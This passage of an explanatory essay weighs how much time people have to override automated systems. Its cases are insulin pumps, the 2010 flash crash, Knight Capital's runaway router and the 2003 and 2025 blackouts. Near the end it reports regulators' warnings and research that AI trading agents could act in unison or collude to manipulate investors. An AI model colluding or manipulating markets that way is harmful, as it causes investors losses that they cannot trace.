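A system without meal entries has to infer from rising glucose that someone has eaten. In the studies that Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed, many of them simulations, meal-detection programs typically took 25 to 40 minutes to detect a meal. The median program detected 88% of meals, and 93% of the meals it reported were real. At those rates, someone who eats three times a day would get a false report about once every five days, and the system might give them insulin for a meal they hadn't eaten.

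Insulin delivered under the skin works over hours, which leaves time to respond. Suppose the wearer's glucose is 150 mg/dL when the pump gives the unneeded dose, and it then falls by 1 mg/dL a minute. It would pass 54 mg/dL after 96 minutes. If sugar takes 15 minutes to work, the wearer has to have some within 81 minutes. If an alarm sounds at 90 mg/dL, after an hour, and the wearer needs five minutes to find juice, 16 minutes remain.

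The pump would meanwhile have suspended insulin, but it can't remove what it has already delivered, so the sugar has to counteract it. If the wearer is unconscious and can't swallow, someone else can give glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release stored glucose. There is no comparable antidote for radiation.

The margin is much smaller at night, because low glucose is reversible only while someone is able to treat it. A wearer who sleeps through the alarm for half an hour has a margin of −9 minutes even with juice on the bedside table, and one who lives alone has nobody to give the glucagon.

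Switching the system off isn't necessarily safer either, because the fallback, in this case ordinary insulin treatment, has its own risks. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in 26 adults on dialysis, whose blood sugar was in range 52.8% of the time with a fully automated system and 37.7% with their usual treatment. One person had a severe low during the automated period, but while the program was not running.

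### When the sensor reads falsely low

All these safeguards depend on a roughly correct glucose reading. On 24 November 2025, Abbott told customers to stop using certain of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because they could read lower than the true level. According to *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* in Becker's Hospital Review, a manufacturing problem affected about 3 million sensors distributed in the United States, though all the reported deaths happened outside the country.

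FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* says Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault by 7 January 2026. An earlier FDA alert listed 736 injuries and seven deaths as of 14 November. In February the agency placed the recall in its most serious class. The reports cover all sensor users, including people who decided on their own insulin doses, so they can't show whether automated delivery made the harm more or less likely.

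The fault is still a severe test for automated delivery, because some systems rely on this sensor. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes one, CamAPS HX, that takes its readings from a FreeStyle Libre 3, and *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* sets out a trial in 244 adults that pairs the two. If a sensor in such a system reads falsely low, the safeguards against a low start to do harm:

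| Safeguard | Glucose really is low | Glucose is high but the sensor reads low |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic suspension | Prevents a further fall | Withholds insulin the wearer needs |
| Alarm | Prompts the wearer to eat sugar | Prompts the wearer to eat sugar, which raises glucose further |
| Looking at the display | Confirms the problem | Confirms a problem that does not exist |
| Separate blood test | Confirms the problem | Reveals the error |

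The wearer is supposed to supervise the program, but both rely on the same sensor, so when it is wrong, both are wrong. A wearer who watches the display closely may even do worse than one who ignores it. Control-room staff face a similar problem when their alarms fail silently, except that here the alarm works and leads the wearer to do the wrong thing.

The ion chambers in the Therac-25 also read too low, which gave the machine and its supervisor the same wrong information. The two devices differ greatly in time-to-harm and reversibility, but they fail on observability for the same reason. However, someone with a faulty glucose sensor usually has hours to discover the error and needs only a finger-prick meter to do so.

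The FDA notice advises patients to use a meter when a reading doesn't match their symptoms or expectations. That relies on someone who may be asleep, or who has stopped thinking about glucose because the system handles it. Routine tests every morning and evening would limit the delay in detecting a persistent sensor error to about 12 hours, though even that may be too long if the pump has stopped delivering insulin.

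Sensors that measure ketones as well as glucose might shorten the delay. Isaacs mentions them in connection with certain drugs, but ketones also rise when the body runs short of insulin, so measuring them could reveal a false glucose reading. This would work only if the two measurements could fail independently, which is less certain if they come from the same patch and the same production line. A second AI that checked the controller's doses would not help if it used the same glucose readings.

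## Two trading failures

Whether anyone can undo a share trade depends on the exchange's rules. Two failures of automated trading in the United States ended very differently, partly because of those rules. In May 2010, share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. In August 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital bought and sold shares for 45 minutes. Most of those trades stood, and the firm nearly failed.

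### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the crash together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carries an edited summary of their report. Prices had already fallen that day on worries about European government debt, and fewer buyers than usual remained. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It was selling the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.

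A program placed the orders. It was set to keep its sales at 9% of the contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, whatever the price, and it completed the whole sale in about 20 minutes. The company had made a similar sale before, partly by hand and partly with programs that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. Many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very large numbers of contracts but never hold many at once. As prices fell, these firms began to pass the same contracts back and forth. In about 15 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9% rule, the program would have sold some 2,400 more contracts in response to that volume alone. It sold faster as volume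 rose, although hardly anyone new was buying.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts selling futures |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Futures fall about 3%. Other firms buy them cheaply and sell shares, so shares fall too |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Futures fall a further 1.7%. Standing offers to buy drop below 1% of the morning's level |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses futures trading for five seconds |
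| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and futures steady and then rise |
| About 2:51 | The program stops selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

The pause came from an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange meant to stop one price fall from setting off the next. The rule worked without anyone having to notice the crash or decide what to do. Prices dropped 1.7% in 15 seconds, too fast for a person to respond in time.

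The pause probably helped. CME Group, which owns the exchange, pointed out that futures stopped falling at that moment while shares, which had no such pause, kept falling. The company was defending its own product, but the regulators also concluded that a pause can give traders time to reassess. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and kept selling while prices rose, so its selling can't explain the crash by itself. It was following the same instruction throughout but did far less damage once buyers had returned.

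The trouble in individual shares came from a safety measure. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their programs to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could investigate. These pauses were supervised autonomy working as intended. The staff could see that prices had collapsed, but not why. They had to consider whether the data were wrong, whether a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about, and whether the exchanges would later cancel their trades. Many firms offered to trade less, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, so they could keep up with only some of their usual shares.

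For each firm, stopping was a sensible fallback. But when many firms stopped at once, the market lost its buyers.

Some shares then had no genuine buyers. Market makers have to quote a price at all times, and those that had withdrawn met this duty with token quotes, such as an offer to buy at a penny or to sell at $100,000. Many of the small investors' orders that traded against these quotes were stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price falls to a set level. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price, but more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices 60% or more away from it.

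After the close, the exchanges and the brokers' own regulator, FINRA, agreed to cancel all of these trades. An investor whose shares had sold at 61% below the earlier price got them back, but one whose shares had sold at 59% below did not. The market as a whole recovered within half an hour, but on a holding of $10,000 the second investor had lost about $5,900 by selling before the price recovered.

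### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. To prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened on 1 August 2012, Knight changed the software of its router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the failure began with code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed.

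The old code, called Power Peg, sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's whole order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg would still stop. In 2012 Knight set out to replace Power Peg with the new code, and reused Power Peg's old signal to switch the new code on. A technician copying the new code missed one of the router's eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

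When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the signal started Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after the customers had their shares. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own and would have to buy back.

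Starting at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Anyone who read the first email would have had until the open to find the missed server, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Senior staff noticed the problem quickly, because a huge position was building up in one of the firm's internal accounts when trading opened. Most of the 45 minutes was therefore override time. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not tell where they were coming from. Knight had no procedure for such an emergency and had not told its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system. The technicians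 looked for the fault while the router kept trading.

In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made things worse, because incoming orders still carried the signal, which now started Power Peg on those servers too. Reverting to an earlier version is a standard remedy in software, and part of the reason that programming seems a safe place for AI agents to start. But it works only if all the changes are reverted together, and Knight reverted the router's code without reverting the signal.

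Disconnecting the router would have been safer, and a fallback was available. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange* quotes Knight's statement that it had told clients that morning to send their orders elsewhere.

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages **about $10.2 million a minute**. Popper (2012), writing in the *New York Times*, gave $10 million, based on Knight's first estimate of $440 million. Wagner (2012) reported Knight's later figure of $461.1 million in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*. The rate is only an average, because the loss also depended on the prices Knight got when it closed out its unwanted positions. It can still be used roughly in the formula for damage that builds up until someone stops it, which gives a loss of about $100 million after ten minutes. Knight had $365 million in cash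 at the end of June, according to Compliance Week's *There's always a silver lining, right?*, and at the average rate its losses passed that sum after about 36 minutes.

By then Knight had also lost the confidence of customers and trading partners. Knight Capital Group (2012) acknowledged that the resulting crisis would have threatened its ability to operate if it had not raised money immediately. On 6 August it agreed to take $400 million from a group of investors in exchange for stock that they could convert into about 267 million ordinary shares. The business survived, but its existing shareholders lost most of their stake.

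### Why most of Knight's trades stood

The New York Stock Exchange reviewed irregular trading in 140 shares and cancelled trades in six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Wizzard Software, a tiny company, rose from the previous day's close of $3.50 to $14.76. The exchange cancelled Wizzard trades at $4.68 or more, according to Mondo Visione's list of cut-offs for each share. A purchase by Knight at $4.60, 31% above the previous close, would therefore have stood. The exchange cancelled no trades in large companies such as General Electric and Citigroup, although Knight had sent unintended orders for them too.

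The cut-offs came from rules that regulators had tightened after the flash crash, when traders complained that nobody had known in advance which trades would be cancelled. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* describes the version for shares whose trading had been paused. Exchanges would cancel a trade if its price was at least 10% away from the price that set off the pause for shares costing up to $25, 5% for those costing up to $50, and 3% for those costing more. Such a rule depends on how abnormal the price was, not on whether the buyer meant to trade, and most of Knight's trades were mistakes at fairly normal prices.

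Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the SEC, defended the result, seeing no good reason to "socialize the losses" from one firm's technology mistakes. Suppose Knight had mistakenly bought 1,000 shares from a pension fund at $20.40 each, and the price then fell back to $20. If the trade stands, Knight loses $400. If the exchange cancels it, the fund returns $20,400 for shares worth $20,000, so the fund loses the $400, although it did nothing wrong. The fund may also have already spent the money on other shares.

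Cancelling Knight's trades would not have repaired all the harm either. The SEC found 37 stocks in which the price moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Someone who bought one of these stocks from a seller other than Knight, at a price Knight had pushed up, would still have overpaid. To put everyone back where they started, an exchange would have had to cancel those trades too, and then the ones that followed from them.

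Even the possibility of cancellation can do damage. During the flash crash, some firms worried that they would buy a share, resell it, and then have the exchange cancel only the purchase, leaving them to deliver a share they no longer had. This was one reason to stay out of a market that badly needed buyers. Clear rules set in advance reduce the problem because buyers then know which trades will stand.

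People therefore decide beforehand whether a trade can be reversed, which they cannot do for a radiation dose. Every loss that a cancellation removes from one party goes to another, so cancellation does well on how much the injured person gets back and how soon, but may do badly on who pays.

Letting the trades stand at least gives firms a reason to be careful, because they bear more of the loss. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms hand over control too early because others bear part of the damage. Knight bore most of the damage from its own failure, yet it had deployed new code without a second check, so responsibility for the loss was not enough to make the firm limit it in advance.

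### Pauses, price bands, limits and kill switches

Regulators and exchanges have since relied more on preventing bad trades than on cancelling them. The four most important controls deal with different failures.

| Control | How it works | In the flash crash | At Knight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading pause, or circuit breaker | Stops everyone from trading one product for a set time | Probably helped futures to recover | Halted some shares, but the router went on trading others |
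| Price band | Refuses trades outside a set price range while other trading continues | Would have prevented the trades at a penny | Would have blocked the wildest prices, but not most of the trades |
| Pre-trade limit | Refuses a firm's orders once they pass an amount set in advance | Little use, since the fund company intended its sale | Would have stopped the router almost at once |
| Kill switch | Cuts one firm off from the exchange | Little use, since no single firm was at fault | Would have ended the losses as soon as someone used it |

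Market-wide pauses already existed in 2010, but prices did not fall far enough on 6 May to trigger them. Within weeks, regulators and exchanges added a five-minute pause for any covered share whose price had changed by 10% in the previous five minutes. The regulators' report also suggested price bands, which US exchanges later adopted. Schapiro credited the new pauses and cancellation rules with limiting the effect of Knight's failure on the market. They did much less to protect Knight itself, because a firm can lose a large sum without moving any single share's price by 10%.

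Pre-trade limits were already compulsory under an SEC rule adopted in November 2010, whose main requirements applied from July 2011, a year before the failure. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the internal account where the unwanted shares piled up, but nothing stopped the router when the account passed that limit. The positions grew by almost $150 million a minute on average, so they would have reached $2 million in about a second. Knight lost around 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, and the same percentage loss on $2 million would have been $140,000.

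Knight believed it complied. Its compliance staff had listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices. It fixed that fault but did not review its other controls, much as the makers of the Therac-25 dealt with one bug at a time. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

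Anyone deciding whether to let an AI trade should therefore test the limit by sending orders that exceed it. Like the circuit added to the Therac-25, a limit that blocks those orders will work whether they come from forgotten code or a trained model. An AI agent with wider access is harder to contain. Knight's router could only send orders, but such an agent might also open a second account or go through another broker, so the limit has to cover everything the agent can reach.

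The SEC and the industry discussed kill switches at a meeting after the Knight failure. A manual switch would still have required someone at Knight or the exchange to be willing to press it, and Knight's staff saw the problem at the opening but did not immediately disconnect the router. An automatic trigger avoids that delay, but it will sometimes cut off a firm that is merely busy.

### AI agents that trade and pay

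An AI agent could do a good job of reading 97 routine emails early in the morning. An agent with authority only to disconnect a firm's router looks like a good candidate for early handover, because if it did so by mistake, customers would send their orders to rival firms for the morning. But if every large firm used the same agent, they might all disconnect at once, and the market would lose its buyers as it did on 6 May.

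Financial supervisors raised this kind of risk repeatedly in 2026. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks autonomous trading agents could make prices swing more if they react in unison, and that new regulation may be necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen in trading, payments and investment services when many agents respond to similar information or deal with one another across institutions (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

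U.S. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr pointed to a likely cause: traders relying on a small group of models trained on overlapping data, a concern reported in EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). The Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, has called on financial institutions to build safeguards against AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). These are warnings about what agents could do, not findings about a crash they have caused.

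Similarity between trading agents makes mass selling far more likely. Suppose 100 firms each use an agent that, on one day in a hundred, misreads the news and sells everything. If the agents err independently, the chance that ten or more of them do this on the same day is less than one in ten million. If they all use one model and make the same mistake together, all 100 sell on the same day two or three times a year. Each firm sees one bad day in a hundred in both cases, so no firm can discover the danger by testing its own agent. A limit on each firm's trading may not prevent it either, because 100 sales that are each within the limit can still overwhelm the buyers.

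Firms that use the same model will not always act alike. They have different customers, holdings and instructions, so one firm's agent may buy what another's sells. Using different models doesn't guarantee different behavior either. The programs of 2010 came from many firms, yet many of them stopped at the same moment because they followed similar rules. A supervisor could test how alike firms' agents are by giving them the same invented news in a simulated market and counting how many sell.

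Shared models could also weaken the remedy that seems to have worked in 2010, a five-second pause in trading. A pause helps if some traders use it to decide that prices have fallen too far, but traders who all consult the same model may come back with the same opinion. An advisory committee had a related doubt soon after the crash, even without AI. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the committee's members thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

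Agents could also do harm without any visible failure. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, included collusion among the risks. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein suggesting that well-informed AI traders could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising and sell because they are falling. Knight's failure was obvious within minutes, but colluding agents might make each trade at a plausible price. Price bands and cancellation rules would then not catch the collusion, and the investors who lost money might never find out why.

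Barr warned of a different problem in payments, where agents may move customers' deposits faster than banks can respond. This can happen without any agent making a mistake, since each may serve its owner well by withdrawing before others do. Suppose a bank can pay out 10% of its deposits before it has to sell assets at a loss, and needs two hours to arrange an emergency loan. If customers withdraw 1% of deposits an hour, the bank has ten hours, which is enough time to get the loan. If their agents withdraw 1% a minute, the bank reaches its limit in ten minutes, 110 minutes before the loan arrives.

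A cancellation rule like the exchanges' would not help here, because a withdrawal has no abnormal price to mark it as an error. The nearest equivalent to a trading pause is a delay on large transfers. If a bank imposes one only when it is in trouble, agents have a reason to withdraw at the first hint of trouble, before the delay begins. A delay on large transfers at every bank, every day, gives them no such reason, but it slows safe transfers too.

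## Two blackouts

A bank can hold a payment for an hour, but power plants have to generate most electricity at the moment someone uses it. Grids have therefore relied for decades on devices that act without prior approval. These usually contain a fault within a fraction of a second, but they helped a local problem spread in the United States and Canada on 14 August 2003, and in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Each blackout cut off power to about 50 million people or more.

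### How a grid stays in balance

North American generators turn in step at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that this frequency rises when power plants produce more than customers use and falls when they produce less. Large deviations can damage turbines. Control programs adjust the plants' output throughout the day. If the frequency still drops too far, automatic devices disconnect customers in blocks until supply and demand match, which engineers call load shedding. In New York in 2003, these devices disconnected the first block at 59.3 hertz and were set to disconnect the last just above 57.5 hertz, where generators start to disconnect to avoid damage.

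Nobody could approve these cuts in time. During the 2003 blackout, the frequency around Detroit fell by 2 hertz a second, and at that rate it drops from 59.3 to 57.5 hertz in 0.9 seconds.

Voltage has to stay within limits too. It depends on reactive power, the energy that electric and magnetic fields around the equipment store and release. Heavily loaded lines consume reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and lightly loaded lines produce it, which raises the voltage.

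Protective relays guard individual lines and generators. The most common type on transmission lines divides the voltage by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio drops sharply and the relay opens the circuit breakers. It opens them immediately for a fault on the nearest 80% of the line and after a slight delay for one near the far end. After a longer delay, it also reacts to faults well beyond the line, in case another relay has failed to respond.

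Relays can act alone because one of their two possible errors is much worse than the other. If a relay disconnects a healthy line, staff can usually switch it back on. If it leaves a short circuit connected, the result may be a fire or wrecked equipment. The same reasoning justifies a reactor that shuts itself down. But this reasoning applies to one line at a time, and many relays can disconnect healthy lines together.

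Operators must also keep the grid able to survive the loss of any single line or power plant. After each loss, the American rules gave them 30 minutes to prepare for the next one, which is enough only if they know the first loss has happened.

### The silent alarm in Ohio

FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. Its alarm software failed shortly after 14:14, when it got stuck on one alarm and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the control system generally kept collecting valid measurements. The operators got no warning that the alarms had stopped, because FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system.

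At 14:41 the server that ran the software failed too. A backup took over its programs, including the stuck one, and failed 13 minutes later. Both failures triggered automatic messages to the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08, checked that its programs were running and believed they had fixed the problem. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms worked, and the operators did not know that anything had failed.

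Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major transmission lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. All three were within their emergency limits, and the first was carrying only 44% of its limit. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

FirstEnergy received repeated warnings by telephone. A neighbouring utility, AEP, called at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, and again at 15:19. The operator answered that he had received no alarms and saw no problem. A nuclear plant reported large voltage swings. At 15:42 an operator finally told the computer staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers", and a few minutes later the shift supervisor warned his manager that they seemed to be losing the system. One operator's log records the loss of alarms at 14:14, but he may have written the entry later.

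The regional coordinator, MISO, was supposed to provide a second check on the grid. Its program for assessing the state of the grid had given a bad result at 12:15, so an analyst switched off the automatic runs to find the cause. He fixed the error, forgot to switch the runs back on and went to lunch. After further trouble, the program did not fully work again until 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade.

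The last chance to prevent the wider blackout ended at 16:05:57, when a fourth major line, Sammis-Star, disconnected. The task force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then could have prevented it. That was about 12% of FirstEnergy's load that afternoon, and 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts that customers eventually lost.

If the harm is the spread of the blackout beyond Ohio, the time-to-harm was 60 minutes from the loss of the first major line. FirstEnergy took about 40 minutes to recognise the emergency. If it had then needed the full 30 minutes that the rules allowed, the time margin would have been about −10 minutes. With the same 30 minutes but an alarm that reported the first loss within a minute, the margin would have been at least 29 minutes.

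The real override time might have been even longer, because FirstEnergy could disconnect few of its customers remotely. It would have had to send staff to switch off the rest, while the amount of load it needed to cut kept growing.

Operators also have a reason to hesitate before shedding load. If one counts only the megawatts lost, cutting off 1,500 to save 61,800 is worthwhile once the chance of a full blackout exceeds 2.4%. But whoever gives the order is sure to cause an outage and, if it works, can't prove that it prevented a blackout. The task force recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines. An automatic scheme triggered by low voltage would not have depended on an operator's willingness to act, but Cleveland and Akron had no such scheme.

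### Seven minutes

The current on the Sammis-Star line was at least 20% above the company's rating, and the voltage at one end had fallen to about 91% of normal. The ratio of voltage to current that the relay measured was therefore at most about three-quarters of its value at full load and normal voltage. The relay treated this as a fault, although the line had no short circuit.

The power moved to other lines, where relays did the same. For three minutes the losses came slowly enough for the grid to settle after each one, but then they accelerated. In the nine seconds from 16:10:36, lines disconnected across Ohio and Michigan, and the whole north-east separated from the rest of the eastern grid. By 16:13 at least 508 generators at 265 power plants had shut down. According to the task force, people can't stop a cascade once it has started.

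For an hour that afternoon, people could have acted if they had known what was happening. In the last seven minutes, knowing would hardly have helped, and neither faster operators nor a faster AI adviser that still needed their approval would have made much difference.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

In the Spanish blackout, the voltage rose instead of falling. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls it the first blackout of its kind in Europe. The panel of 49 members, led by two people from grid companies that the blackout did not affect, found no single cause.

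The voltage began to vary noticeably at about 10:30. Later in the morning, power started to swing back and forth across the grid, and the Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure to reduce the swings. This worked, but it also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. The voltage was still within limits, though Spain's upper limit of 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, was unusually close to the level at which power plants disconnect.

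Power plants can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, but some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required. Many solar and wind plants absorbed it only in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. For example, a plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 units if it halved its output because the market price had changed. That would raise the voltage, possibly when the grid needed it to fall.

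The operators also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. They had disconnected some earlier, when the swings made the voltage low, and had to reconnect them by hand. By 12:32 they had about 58% of the reactors' capacity connected, and they ran out of time to add the rest.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 megawatts disconnect near Granada |
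| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary power lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

The last two times come from Power Magazine, which also explains the chain reaction. Every plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The three early losses totaled about 2,000 megawatts, or 8% of Spain's demand, and within seconds the country had lost all its power.

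The peninsula's grid lost synchronism 22 seconds after the loss near Granada. An operator who understood the danger instantly and needed one minute to connect a reactor would have been 38 seconds late. According to a section of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), the voltage stayed more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds. European reporting rules count high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so the grid collapsed before a violation had officially occurred.

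Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, puts the last reconnections at around 17 hours. It also rejects the popular explanation that Spain had too much renewable energy. The expert panel's findings support this, since the problem was how the plants controlled voltage, which better rules and settings can change.

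### Where automatic protection helped and where it spread the failure

Automatic protection did a lot of good in 2003. Relays split the grid along its long, weak lines, and everything south and west of the split kept its power. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces also stayed on, as an island with roughly enough generation for its customers. Generators that shut down in time were in good condition to help rebuild the grid. Without them, the outage could have lasted much longer.

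But the backup settings meant to detect faults far beyond a relay's own line made the cascade faster and wider, because they reacted to overloads that were not faults. Many generators also disconnected sooner than they needed to for their own protection. Some had relays that acted when the voltage fell to 90% of normal. The task force thought the threshold should be no higher than 80%, if such relays were necessary at all. Load shedding was meant to cut demand to match supply, but these early disconnections reduced the supply. New York shed more than 10,000 megawatts of demand, and much of the state still lost power.

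Spain's generators had a similar problem in the opposite direction. Many of their protection settings broke the rules or didn't suit the needs of the grid, according to ENTSO-E. Some plants disconnected before the voltage on the main grid had passed its limits, according to a Spanish government inquiry reported by Balkan Green Energy News. Others didn't control their own disconnection. Many renewable plants share a connecting substation owned by someone else, and EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, found that overvoltage protection cut off the whole substation.

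Load shedding also failed. It started as designed when the frequency fell, but it is meant to correct a shortage of generation, which was only part of the problem. The voltage was also too high, and disconnecting customers raises it further by leaving lines more lightly loaded. The Spanish government's report concluded that load shedding may have made the surge worse, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*.

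In both blackouts, equipment that protected itself left the grid as a whole worse off, much as the trading firms made the flash crash worse when they all stopped buying. An AI controller could make the same mistake while following its instructions perfectly. As with trading agents, testing one controller alone would not reveal the problem.

Even with such simple devices, investigators could not fully explain what happened. In 2003, they got no useful information about the cause from 40% of the generators that shut down. In Spain, the panel could not establish the cause of most of the later disconnections, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*. If a trained model had made these decisions, investigators would need a record of everything it measured and did, and the grid's owners would have to arrange for that record beforehand.

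### How the two blackouts do on the criteria

| | August 2003 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in which people could act | About an hour after the first major line failed | About two hours after the voltage began to vary |
| What stopped them | They did not know that lines had failed | They were acting, but switched the reactors by hand |
| Final collapse | About seven minutes | Under half a minute |
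| Time to restore supply | Up to four days in parts of the United States | 12 to 17 hours |

The grid's time-to-harm can be an hour or a few seconds, depending on how close the grid already is to its limits. An hour before Sammis-Star failed, losing one more line would have been routine. An AI that mistakenly disconnects a line may therefore do no harm on an ordinary day but black out a region when the grid is near its limits. A good record on ordinary days is little evidence that the AI will be safe under those conditions.

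Restoring electricity takes much longer than losing it. Spain's grid collapsed about 90 seconds after the first losses of generation, and recovery took 16 hours. Recovery also depends on having staff who can run the equipment by hand, as Ukrainian crews did after a cyberattack in 2015.

Much of the harm from a blackout remains after power returns. A 16-hour outage may kill someone at home who depends on a ventilator with a four-hour battery. Hospitals have generators, but those can fail too. The 2003 blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion, and Canadians lost 18.9 million hours of work. The sectors are ordered by how reversible the harm is for the person harmed, and by that measure a blackout is only partly reversible.

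The Spanish case is also a reason not to leave the grid until near the end of the order, because people kept control of the reactors and were too slow. Switching a reactor on by mistake lowers the local voltage, but there is usually time to switch it off again, so this task is a good candidate for automatic control. A device without AI that connects the reactor above a set voltage would be enough, as long as its owner has checked that it won't interfere with nearby controls. ENTSO-E's panel recommends better voltage control and defence plans that can handle fast voltage changes, and considers the technology ready.

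In Ohio, by contrast, prior approval could have worked. In the 60 minutes available, software could have detected the lost lines, calculated that 1,500 megawatts of load had to be disconnected and prompted an operator to approve it, but a request at 16:09 would have been too late.

### AI as forecaster and adviser

Grid operators have so far described AI mostly in this advisory role. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning that improves forecasts and gives operators real-time recommendations. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), PJM, a large operator in the eastern United States, expected AI to take time to reach its potential.

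Forecasting is a sensible place to start. If an AI predicts tomorrow's demand badly, operators can see the error as the day goes on and call on reserve plants, which usually costs some money. Recommendations are riskier than they sound, because ERCOT wants them to speed up decisions at critical moments, when an operator has the least time to question them. Under the American military's safety standard, software that displays such recommendations would be classed with software that controls the machinery.

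FirstEnergy's operators made their worst decisions because they trusted an alarm system that had stopped working. An AI that sorts thousands of alarms and shows only the important ones could fail in the same way, since an empty screen might mean a quiet grid or a broken model. A partial remedy is to send a test alarm every five minutes and show the operator when the last one arrived. With this test, FirstEnergy would have discovered the failure by about 14:20, some 80 minutes sooner than it did.

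A model could still pass that test and hide a real alarm that it wrongly judged unimportant. The test would also have to mix realistic faults into ordinary data. Neighbours should also keep their own measurements and software. In 2003 AEP and others had accurate information about FirstEnergy's lines all afternoon. If every control room had relied on the same model, they might all have missed the problem.

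### Letting AI act on the grid

Closed-loop control, in which a machine measures the grid and acts on it without human approval, is much older than modern AI. Relays do it, as do the programs that adjust power plants to demand. AI is now a candidate for some of this work. IEEE PES PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, from a committee of electrical engineers, lists two emerging uses: detecting slowly developing voltage instability early, and using neural networks to detect faults that draw little current, as when a live wire falls on dry ground.

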